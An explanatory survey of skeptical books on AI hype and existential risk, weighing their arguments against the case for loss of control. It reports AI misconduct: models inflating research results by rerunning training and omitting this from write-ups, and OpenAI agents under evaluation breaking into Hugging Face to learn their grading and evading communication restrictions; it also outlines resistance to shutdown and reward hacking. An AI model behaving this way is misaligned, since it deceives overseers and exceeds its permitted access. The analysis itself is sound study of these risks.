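# Skeptical Popular Books on AI: Hype, Existential Risk and the Record So Far

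## Which books are these, and what do they argue against?

The seven main skeptical books on artificial intelligence (AI), by academics and other writers, came out between September 2019 and June 2026. They tell general readers that companies, reporters and some researchers oversell AI, a practice usually called AI hype. Some of the authors also reject a warning, endorsed by many AI researchers and heads of AI companies, that advanced AI could lead to human extinction. The authors disagree with one another about how well AI works and how dangerous it could become.

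### The books in order of date

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had sold a machine-learning company to Uber, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published *Rebooting AI* with Pantheon in September 2019. They argue that AI's successes up to then, such as beating people at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, came in closed systems with fixed rules. They also argue that machines would need common sense and deep understanding before anyone could trust them in a car or a doctor's office.

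Erik Larson, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, followed in 2021 with *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (Harvard University Press). He argues against the view that human-level AI is inevitable, though he does not deny that it is possible, as The Wire Science's review, *In Erik Larson's New Book, a Cogent Case Against the Inevitability of True AI*, points out. His main argument is that general intelligence requires abduction, the inference from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that would explain it, and that current methods do not provide it.

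Marcus wrote *Taming Silicon Valley* (MIT Press, 17 September 2024) alone, and this time his subject was the companies' conduct. He writes that they expect the public to bear the costs of AI-made misinformation and fraud "without them paying a nickel" (quoted in Hendrix, 2024, *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley*), and he calls for stricter regulation.

A week later Princeton University Press published *AI Snake Oil* (2024) by Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a former Facebook engineer then working on his doctorate there. They define snake oil as AI that "does not and cannot work as advertised", a phrase that Science News' *A new book tackles AI hype* quotes. They find most of it in predictive AI, which companies and governments buy to forecast whether a person will reoffend, drop out of college or do well in a job.

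Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, published *More Everything Forever* with Basic Books in April 2025. He argues that technology billionaires' promises of superintelligent machines and space colonies rest on bad science and help justify the power those billionaires hold now.

*The AI Con* (2025), by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, appeared the same spring, from Harper in the United States and The Bodley Head in Britain. Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Hanna is a sociologist who once worked on Google's Ethical AI team. They host a podcast that mocks AI hype. They argue that "AI" is a marketing term for various kinds of automation, and that its sellers get rich by replacing good services and steady jobs with poor imitations.

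The latest of the seven is *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* (2026) by Cory Doctorow, a science fiction author and activist. MCD, an imprint of Farrar, Straus and Giroux, published it on 23 June, and Verso published it in Britain. A reverse centaur is a worker who serves a machine instead of being helped by one. On the Lawfare podcast with Rozenshtein, Klonick and colleagues (2026), Doctorow argued that the investment bubble and the new ways of arranging work matter more than what the technology can do.

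### What the main terms mean

Part of the disagreement arises because the word "AI" covers different technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor open their book with an imaginary world where "vehicle" is the only word for any means of transport. People there argue furiously over whether vehicles are good for the environment, without noticing that one side means bikes and the other means trucks.

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models (LLMs). An LLM learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of writing, and its developers then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. LLMs are a form of generative AI, which produces text, images, code or sound. They have little in common with the predictive software that a bank or court might use to score people.

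Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work a person can do, though definitions vary and these books dispute them. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify because it was good only at chess.

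Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers or users intend. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from control, explaining that a perfectly aligned system would remain controllable, but that developers might also control a misaligned one with enough safeguards. Developers lose control when they can no longer reliably predict or steer what a system does. An existential risk is a threat to humanity as a whole. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) includes extinction, the lasting disempowerment of humanity, and a collapse of civilisation too severe to recover from.

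### The argument for existential risk

Bostrom set out the argument's two central ideas in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher, later broke the argument into six premises. Thorstad (2026) reproduces them in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* to criticise them. In plain words, the argument is as follows.

1. Developers will build very capable AI that can make plans and act on them. Carlsmith expects this to be feasible by 2070, and expects strong incentives to do it.
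2. A system can be highly capable and have almost any goal. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, and a machine could put that skill to work for a noble end or a pointless one. Even a system that understood morality perfectly need not care about it.
3. Most goals give a system reasons to gain resources and to resist shutdown. This is instrumental convergence. A machine that no longer exists cannot pursue its goal, and neither can one whose owners have given it a different goal, so it has reason to prevent both. More computing power, better technology and more raw material would help with nearly anything.
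4. Developers cannot yet reliably give an AI the goals they want. They reward it during training for something they can measure, which may come apart from what they care about. One system, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, and in a setting full of keys it collected keys and ignored the chests.
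5. Humans could therefore lose control of a system more capable than they are, and fail to get it back.

In Bostrom's best-known illustration, from the 2003 paper, a well-meaning team mistakenly builds a superintelligence whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips. It resists every attempt to alter that goal and turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. The machine need not hate people to be a danger to them, because they could interfere with production and their bodies are material it could use.

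Orthogonality is a modest claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Bostrom leaves open which ones developers are likely to produce. The argument for catastrophe depends mostly on instrumental convergence, where Thorstad sees a gap. He observes that money would help him with many of his aims, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. To conclude that catastrophe would follow, defenders of the argument must show that AI systems would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad thinks that neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems about power-seeking show this. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also concedes that nobody has yet produced a satisfactory general proof. Bostrom himself allowed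 for exceptions, since an agent that has equally strong rivals or lacks easy ways to expand might find it wasteful to accumulate resources.

In a small experiment, Thorstad also told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence against the idea of a machine that takes every instruction absurdly literally. It is much weaker evidence against the orthogonality thesis, because a correct answer is evidence that a system knows what people value, while the worry was always about what it would pursue.

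Experiments give the argument some support, but little of it is firm. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of eight properties that bear on loss of control, including strategic deception and the ability to self-replicate. They rated the evidence "weakly plausible", which is not a probability but means that the evidence points towards the risk and comes largely from artificial test settings. For situational awareness, roughly a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, the evidence leaned against the risk. Uuk and co-author Koivula work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, so their restraint makes the findings somewhat more credible. But the systems they covered date from mid-2025 or earlier, which is old for this subject.

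More than 100 independent experts guided the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. According to a summary by ASIS International, a security association, the report records wide disagreement among experts about loss of control of AI, which some call implausible and others think likely enough to worry about.

### Where the authors stand

These authors doubt different things about AI's abilities. Most, but not all, are relaxed about catastrophe from advanced AI. The table shows roughly where they stand.

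| Authors | Doubt about AI's abilities | Concern about severe risk from advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus and Davis (2019) | High | Low, if designers are wise |
| Larson (2021) | High | Low |
| Marcus (2024) | High | High, but not about imminent doom |
| Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) | High for predictive AI, moderate for generative AI | Moderate, mainly about misuse by people |
| Becker (2025) | High | Low |
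| Bender and Hanna (2025) | High | Low |
| Doctorow (2026) | A side issue for him | Low; he fears the investment bubble |

Marcus is the hardest to place. Kirkus Reviews' *Taming Silicon Valley* quotes him as writing, "What we have now is a mess, seductive but unreliable," but the publisher's summary of the book lists "even our extinction" among the possible outcomes. In the chapter that Fortune printed as *How Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and the Silicon Valley elite manipulate the public* (2024), he assures readers that AI is not about to kill them and complains that no company has offered a plausible account of how it soon could. A few pages later, he compares executives who play down AI's risks to cigarette manufacturers. So he ranks high on both doubt about current AI and concern about its risks, though he does not expect a sudden end to humanity. He sounded calmer in 2019. His co-author Davis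 had already answered Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), disputing that ethical behaviour is especially hard to build into a machine.

Bender and Hanna have no such mixed feelings. Their first chapter begins at a forum in late 2023 where Senator Chuck Schumer asked his guests for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to AI killing everyone. The answers ranged from 0 to 90 percent. Bender and Hanna say these figures come from "fantasy rather than data or empirical fact". They do think AI harms people, and they turn next to Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his two young daughters after face-recognition software wrongly matched him to a thief.

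Narayanan and Kapoor fall between these positions on both counts. Kapoor said in Princeton Engineering's interview, *AI Snake Oil*, that generative AI has been improving "at frankly a very impressive rate", but their book concludes that predictive AI will probably never work, because human behaviour is so hard to predict. In their chapter on existential risk, they identify fallacies in the popular case that AI poses such a risk. According to their summary in AI as Normal Technology's *Start reading the AI Snake Oil book online*, they also discuss defences that would make society more resilient whether or not advanced AI is a threat. They worry far more about what people will do with AI than about what AI will do on its own.

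### Three claims that often run together

Critics of AI often argue together that AI does not work, that it will not become dangerous by itself, and that talk of danger benefits the companies selling AI. Any one of these claims could be true even if the other two were false.

Whether AI works depends on the product and the time, so answers become outdated. Marcus and Davis wrote before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, as did Larson, while Bender and Hanna finished writing in late 2024. A system too weak to plan cannot take over anything, so AI's incompetence undercuts the extinction argument for as long as it lasts. But incompetent AI can still do harm, as the Detroit software did when it failed.

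One can also think that AI works very well and still deny that it will become dangerous by itself. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning behind opinions on AI risk, describes four optimists who rely on human oversight, including shutdown protocols and kill switches. They disagree with Bostrom about whether people can control AI, so a better chatbot would not settle the dispute.

The remaining claim concerns motives. Bender and Hanna call the language of p(doom) "a ruse", and the publisher's description of Doctorow's book calls tales of a robot apocalypse "a calculated attempt" to make AI look powerful. Marcus adds that such tales raise share prices and draw attention away from misinformation. These claims may be right about the companies, but they cannot explain where the argument came from, since Bostrom published the paperclip example twelve years before OpenAI was founded.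 A warning can also be true even if companies profit from it. And Marcus accuses technology executives of both exaggerating AI's powers to please investors and playing down its harms to escape regulation. If companies can profit from both alarm and reassurance, knowing who profits does not show whether the danger is real.

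## What is the case in AI Snake Oil against existential risk?

Narayanan and Kapoor answer the argument for existential risk in chapter 5 of *AI Snake Oil*. They reject the story in which an AI crosses some threshold, rapidly improves itself and then overpowers humanity. Unlike their case against predictive AI, this answer does not depend on AI being useless. They consider AGI a "serious long-term possibility", in the words of *Six principles for thinking about AI risk*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI that lays out the chapter as six arguments. Three of the arguments concern how fast AI can progress. The other three concern whether a very capable AI could overpower people, and how to prepare in case one tries.

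### Generality as a ladder

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the history of computing as a ladder, with each rung making it easier to get a computer to do something new. The earliest computing devices did one job each, such as tabulating a census. General-purpose computers let people change the job by writing new software instead of building a new machine. With machine learning, they could supply a dataset and a learning algorithm rather than write the software. With a pretrained model such as GPT-4, users don't need the dataset either, because they can describe the task in plain English. Narayanan and Kapoor do not know how many rungs remain, or whether any current innovation is the next one. They conclude that no line separates "general" AI from the rest, so there is no reason to expect everything to change on the day a company announces AGI.

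Generality has grown in steps so far, but that history doesn't show how large the next step will be, and a very large one would have much the same effect as a threshold. A reader commenting on the Understanding AI article similarly argued that nobody can rule out that highly capable AI is about one breakthrough away. A sudden, broad jump in ability would therefore defeat the argument. One place to look for such a jump is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe as above the trend for earlier reasoning models. This is faster progress, but not a leap to a different kind of system.

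### AI that helps to build AI

Recursive self-improvement is AI speeding up the building of better AI, which speeds up the work again. People who fear it imagine a company using thousands of copies of a model as good as its human researchers to develop the next model. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that programmers have been automating their own work for decades. Compilers, for example, spared them from writing in binary by translating languages such as Fortran into machine code. Generative AI now turns English into code, "albeit imperfectly". Understanding AI further concludes that by the time a company reaches AGI, it may have automated so much already that AGI has little left to speed up.

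But earlier tools, including compilers, left people to decide what work was worth doing. If AI also chose the research questions and judged the results, no step would have to wait for a human, and the history of compilers would be a poor guide to what happened next. The argument therefore depends on how much research AI can do alone, which several groups tried to measure in 2026.

OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing the code that serves models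 to users. OpenAI says humans are still central to the work, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

These are a company's estimates of its own product's performance. Researchers also probably give agents tasks they expect the agents to manage, so the 46 percent figure can't be applied to research as a whole. Even so, the rate doubled in seven months.

In a harder test, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen (Owen, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each AI had 3,000 hours on graphics processors, the chips used for training, and no internet access. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and the technique from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did not improve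 performance.

Both models also inflated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their transcripts show that they recognised what this would do. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. Newer models whose training data probably included the human paper still did not fully solve the task. In a summary with the same title, Owen and Bye (2026) infer that both having ideas and carrying them out remain bottlenecks. They judge AI to be far from automating AI research but add that progress "has been exceptionally fast". Results from one task cannot settle how far away that is.

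*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in AI as Normal Technology, describes a test that Narayanan and Kapoor ran with a larger team. The team gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. The papers' original authors reviewed the agents' work and rejected both attempts. The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them because of poor data. They responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of changing course, and left more than half of one budget unspent. The team acknowledges that two papers are a small sample, that the reviewers knew an AI had done the work, and that the team's leaders are known for doubting explosive progress.

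Narayanan and Kapoor use Amdahl's law to explain why partial automation might not matter much. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole process speeds up by 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). Suppose AI makes half of research a hundred times faster. The other half takes as long as before, so research as a whole goes only about twice as fast. But the same formula gives a ninefold speed-up if AI can take on 90 percent of the work, and a fiftyfold one at 99 percent. The law is a good reason not to infer an intelligence explosion from success at coding, but it doesn't rule one out if the human share of the work keeps shrinking.

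METR, an organisation that tests AI models, randomly assigned people to use either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 to make a training script run faster. In this pilot, reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight. A script's running time is easy to measure, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect quick progress on such tasks. In METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities relevant to AI research and development are becoming harder to measure.

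So far the evidence favours Narayanan and Kapoor's picture of partial automation with people still in charge. They would be wrong if agents came to match researchers at open-ended work and AI progress as a whole then accelerated sharply. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, takes that possibility seriously enough to call for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Even without a sudden break, progress that doubles steadily can leave institutions little time to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore need a further argument to show that progress will be slow as well as smooth.

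### Learning from the real world

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, beyond some point, AI can improve only through long periods of contact with the world, because it needs data that it can't get otherwise. To design rockets, a model needs data about rockets, and no amount of French literature will help. They point out that most human knowledge is tacit, meaning that people have it but cannot write it down. Other knowledge comes from experiments on people, such as drug trials and changes to tax policy, which take time however clever the experimenter is.

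AI Snake Oil uses the self-driving car as its example. Many companies had working prototypes by the late 2010s, but Waymo took more than a decade to launch its first driverless taxi service, because it takes long experience to encounter the rare situations that occur on the road. An AGI would also have to learn about social life.

This is probably the strongest part of the chapter, and some recent evidence supports it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's daily work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on its index.

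The argument would fail if AI could learn from a few attempts what now takes it thousands. Epoch AI has found an early sign of this. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou reports that three recent models were the first to improve substantially over ten plays of a board game. This is a small step, because a board game is much tidier than a hospital or a tax office. The argument also has a gap, since an AI does not need all human knowledge to be dangerous. Hacking, for example, takes place entirely in software, where an agent can practise easily and see at once whether an attempt has worked.

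### People with AI against AI alone

Many people who warn about superintelligence argue that humans dominate chimpanzees and other animals because humans are more intelligent, so a still more intelligent machine would dominate humans. Narayanan and Kapoor think this mistakes the source of human power. Prehistoric people could shape their environment only slightly better than animals could, and humans gained their present power from technology. AI is another such technology, and people will have it too. The authors therefore see no reason to expect AI acting alone to be more capable than people using AI.

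This argument is partly right, since a rogue system would face governments, companies and armies with their own AI, whereas in the paperclip story it faces unaided humans. But chimpanzees had just as long to invent technology and did not, so intelligence must have mattered as well.

The conclusion also requires people to add something that the AI lacks. People no longer do this at chess, and in a 2025 essay Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a person paired with a chess computer can hardly do better than defer to it. They expect few important tasks to become like chess in this respect. As a test, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

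The argument also requires that people can trust the AI they use for defense. If the same training flaw made many systems unreliable at once, people could not count on one to restrain another. Anyone who uses this argument to play down alignment must still explain how the defenders keep control of their own AI.

### Attackers and defenders

Hackers have long had software that finds bugs faster than a person can. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this has not ruined computer security because defenders use the same tools, and a multibillion-dollar security industry does most of the development. They think such tools have, on balance, made software safer, and they expect AI to continue the pattern. The reader who commented on the Understanding AI article was unconvinced, and compared the argument to the claim that the answer to gun crime is a good guy with a gun.

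Equal access to tools is not enough to protect defenders if defence takes longer than attack. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which an open-weight model, one that anybody can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model exploited flaws that developers had already written fixes for, but the fixes had not yet reached users. The defenders had found the flaws first, yet attackers could still have exploited them before users installed the fixes.

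The damage that such tests suggest has not yet shown up in data on actual attacks. In the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) points to Epoch AI data in which cyber incidents stayed flat after the release of Fable 5. A few months without a rise is somewhat reassuring, but attackers, like everyone else, may take time to adopt new tools.

### Protecting specific targets

The chapter's policy argument starts from the fact that nobody has built a superintelligence, so researchers can only guess which alignment techniques would work on one. Narayanan and Kapoor call such research "inherently limited". But the harms people fear from AI mostly have familiar forms. For example, a laboratory can already create a dangerous virus without AI. Better laboratory security and controls on the components needed to engineer viruses would reduce that danger whether it came from a careless scientist,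 a terrorist or an AI. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer such measures to laws that focus on the models themselves, like California's failed bill SB 1047, which would have required companies to certify their models as safe before release.

These measures are worth taking whoever is right about superintelligence. They would be insufficient if an AI found a way to cause harm that nobody had thought to block, which becomes more likely as AI becomes more inventive. The argument would also be weaker if methods for aligning present systems worked on much more capable ones, because alignment research would then be less speculative than *AI Snake Oil* assumes.

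### From the book to "AI as Normal Technology"

In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor expanded these arguments into a long essay, "AI as Normal Technology". They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world without escaping human control. They apply the word to AI today, to its foreseeable future and to how people should treat it.

The essay divides technological change into stages. Invention produces a new method, innovation turns it into products, and diffusion spreads those products through society as people and organisations change their habits to use them. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives LLMs as an example of invention and an AI code editor as an example of innovation. Diffusion begins when individuals use such an editor to make simple apps, and could eventually lead to software tailored to each person.

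Diffusion is usually the slow part. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station, until owners redesigned their buildings and reorganised work around electricity. Speaking to the technology publisher O'Reilly, Narayanan drew a small modern parallel using figures from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. About a year after reasoning models came out, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7 percent of its paying users used them on a given day. AI use has grown quickly since then, and Stewart reports that near-daily use has more than doubled.

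Narayanan and Kapoor base their view of risk on these stages. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) restates their central claim that AI brings benefits and risks when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. Society therefore has many chances to intervene between the laboratory and any disaster, and need not worry so much about how fast AI's abilities grow. They argue in the same essay that Bostrom's paperclip machine would never get the chance to take over, because a system that took orders so literally would fail at simpler jobs first. They regard deception by AI as an engineering problem, and expect companies to keep AI under control mainly because of market forces, since badly controlled systems make poor products.

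*AI is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects to concluding that AI is like past technologies because its effects are gradual. Electricity spread slowly, but it never pursued goals or looked for ways around its safeguards. A technology that did these things would not be normal even if it spread slowly, though the slow spread would give people time to react.

Narayanan and Kapoor are turning the essay into a book. In September 2025, they planned to finish it in late 2026 and publish it in 2027. It had not appeared by early December 2026.

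### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating gained access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were trying to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Other OpenAI agents used an old wiki to communicate with each other despite restrictions, and some attacked a software repository.

Narayanan and Kapoor responded on 14 September with an essay of more than 13,000 words, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026). Safety advocates mostly saw a failure of alignment that would get worse as agents learned to hide their reasoning, while security professionals mostly saw a company that had neglected basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan agree with the security professionals that known methods of control would have prevented the break-in.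 They also agree with the safety advocates that new policies are urgent, because controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem. They want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, and would put additional money into control before alignment.

In the essay, Kapoor and Narayanan list their errors. They had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also given too little weight to AI's jaggedness, its tendency to be far better at some tasks than at others, and so underestimated how quickly it could improve at cybersecurity. They now think AI may plausibly shift the advantage in cybersecurity towards attackers, a considerable retreat from their position in chapter 5.

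They also admitted that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test AI, and this admission matters more for the theory. The Hugging Face agents did their damage during an evaluation, before any customer had used them, so the slow spread of products through society could not have prevented it. The claim that risks come with deployment needs an exception for systems that can act on the outside world from inside a laboratory.

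Kapoor and Narayanan say much of their framework has held up, especially what they call the continuity hypothesis. As they expected, rogue behaviour became public while agents were still far from being able to cause serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. The public reacted fiercely, and Kapoor and Narayanan credit safety advocates with keeping up the pressure.

The timing makes this less reassuring. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking the first anniversary of the book of the same name, say that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May. By their account, the company disclosed the problem only at the end of July, and the public learned in August that it was much worse than the first announcements had implied. They campaign against building superhuman AI, so they have reason to stress the delay. But if their dates are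 right, the early warning took more than two months to reach the people who were supposed to act on it, and agents that were better at hiding might have taken longer to find.

### An objection from the other side

Audrey Watters, who writes about education technology, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor concede too much to the industry. In her talk *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026), given on 23 November 2026, she asked what had changed since they called AI snake oil. She does not believe AI has started to work as advertised, and suggests that people may have grown used to deception. She also rejects predictions of extinction, which she thinks exaggerate AI's abilities and ignore society's power to respond.

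She objects mainly to the word "normal", which to her implies that technology moves in one direction, called progress, and that people must adapt to it. She draws on the historian David Noble, who argued that scientists and engineers serve the interests of owners and government agencies while presenting themselves as neutral. She argues that calling AI normal makes the decisions of powerful people look like the ordinary course of events.

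Watters admits that her reading may be ungenerous, and in one respect it is. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly reject the idea that technology determines its own future, and they never say that AI is harmless or that its effects are predictable. They can also call AI normal without believing that every product works. Still, they treat obstacles to AI's spread partly as a policy problem, because slow adoption could deprive people of its benefits, while Watters wants people to be free to refuse AI altogether. The comparison with electricity is little help to a school deciding whether to buy a chatbot, because it describes how a technology spread after people had decided they wanted it.

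## What do Emily Bender and Alex Hanna mean by calling AI a con?

Like Watters, Bender and Hanna believe the industry deceives its customers, and *The AI Con* is their account of how. They define a con as "a bill of goods you are being sold to line someone's pockets". They say a few large companies get rich on other people's writing, art, data and labour. They allow that some of the sellers believe their own marketing, even though the word "con" suggests deliberate fraud. They care more about whether the marketing sells than whether the sellers believe it.

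### One name for five kinds of automation

Their argument starts with the name. Since Bender and Hanna regard "AI" as marketing, they would rather talk about automation and ask what exactly a product automates. They distinguish five kinds:

- making decisions, such as setting bail or screening job applicants
- classifying things, such as matching a face in security footage to a driver's licence
- recommending things, such as films or social media posts
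- converting information between formats, such as speech into text or English into French
- generating text and images, as ChatGPT does

When sellers call all of these products AI, each one seems more credible because of the others. Chatbots add the most credibility, because people find it hard to read fluent language without imagining a mind behind it. Someone impressed by ChatGPT may then trust a program that decides who gets welfare benefits. Sellers don't use the name for every machine that outperforms people, such as calculators, which are far better at arithmetic.

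Bender's (2026) Oxford encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* traces the term to a funding proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College. John McCarthy and his co-authors needed a name to cover a mixed set of problems and appeal to a funder. They also wanted to set their work apart from cybernetics, Norbert Wiener's neighbouring field.

That history is little evidence about present systems, since a name that began as marketing can come to fit. Bender also writes that the products sold as AI are separate systems, each built for one purpose, even when they share components. This is true of a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, but it's no longer true of the leading chatbots, which can translate a letter, describe a photograph and write software. The warning about borrowed credibility still holds for predictive AI, because the gains in chatbots' accuracy have not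 made it more accurate.

In *CBR*, a review of the opening chapter, Pirli (2026) remarks that a polemic needs to define what it opposes. If AI is not one thing, no single verdict can cover it, and each product needs its own evidence. Bender and Hanna accept this up to a point. They approve of spell-checkers and of software that shows radiologists which parts of a scan need the most scrutiny. Bender told the technology news site GeekWire that she will never call AI good because she doesn't think "AI is a thing", though she agrees that automation has its uses.

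### The octopus and the parrot

Bender and Hanna next argue that language models produce plausible sequences of words without meaning anything by them, and that readers supply the understanding. Bender had made this case in academic papers well before the book. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), she and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist, argued that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning. They defined form as the observable part of language, such as sounds or marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between those forms and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language.

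They illustrated the argument with a story about two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. After listening for a long time, it can predict very accurately how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

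The octopus handles small talk well. Then A invents a catapult for coconuts, sends B the instructions and asks how well it works. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, so it can't build the catapult. But it has noticed that B usually praises A's inventions, so it sends praise. A may be satisfied, although all the meaning in the reply comes from A's interpretation. Later, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. To work out something new, the octopus would have to connect the words to bears and sticks, and it can't. Bender and Koller gave A's plea to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and none of its replies would have helped A.

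A year later, Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* ("stochastic" means involving chance). They wrote that a language model stitches together pieces of language according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to meaning. Much of the paper concerned practical problems. Large models take a lot of energy to train, and their training data is full of prejudice and too vast for anyone to check. People may also mistake the fluent output for the words of someone who means them.

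Bender's encyclopedia article explains why people make this mistake. Readers interpret words by considering what they know about the author and what that person must have been trying to convey. They do the same out of habit with a machine's text, and so imagine an author who isn't there. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist, saw this happen in the 1960s with his chatbot ELIZA, which mostly turned people's statements back into questions. If someone typed "You hate me", it might ask what made them think so. His secretary knew it was a program, but still asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

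This part of the argument is convincing whatever one thinks about modern chatbots. ELIZA plainly understood nothing, yet people felt understood by it, so that feeling is poor evidence of understanding. The example leaves open whether other systems that give people the same feeling understand anything.

### Replies to the octopus

One reply is that text contains information about the world because the people who wrote it lived in it. Kenneth Li and colleagues tested a small version of this idea in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They trained a model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They could then work out the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the model predicted moves that were legal in the new one. So a system that only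 predicts sequences can build something like a map of what produced them. Othello is far simpler than the world people write about, and the study doesn't show that a model intends to communicate, but "parrot" is still a poor description of a system that keeps track of the game.

The bear example is also weaker than it was, because current chatbots give sensible advice about fending off a bear with sticks. Bender and Koller's defenders can fairly answer that the internet contains a lot of writing about bears, whereas the octopus had read only two people's messages. But then the octopus failed partly because it had read too little, and not only because it had no experience of life on land.

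Bender's article contains a similar example. In "The police denied the protestors a permit because they feared violence", "they" most likely means the police. If "feared" becomes "advocated", it most likely means the protestors. A translator into French has to know which, because the choice of pronoun depends on it. Bender says that a program can approximate the answer from patterns in text, but that in general the task requires understanding. Current models handle such sentences easily. If patterns can approximate understanding this well, a buyer can no longer use the claim that models lack meaning to predict their mistakes.

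Another reply is that models now learn from more than text. Developers train them on images, let them take actions in software, and reward them when a program they write passes its tests or a calculation is correct. Bender and Koller had already accepted in 2020 that a system might learn some meaning from data that connects language to something else. Their argument therefore applies in full only to systems trained on form alone, which excludes many of today's systems.

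Bender now focuses more on how AI is tested. She argues that researchers infer abilities such as reasoning from scores on limited sets of questions, without a theory of how the system produces its answers. The researchers may therefore see reasoning where there is only a model of which words follow which. This is a good reason to distrust high test scores, but the argument is weaker when a model writes a program that runs correctly, because the program works however anyone interprets it.

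People can also accept everything Bender says about meaning but still deny that it matters much. A chess program wins without knowing what a bishop is, and the OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face whether or not they understood what they were doing.

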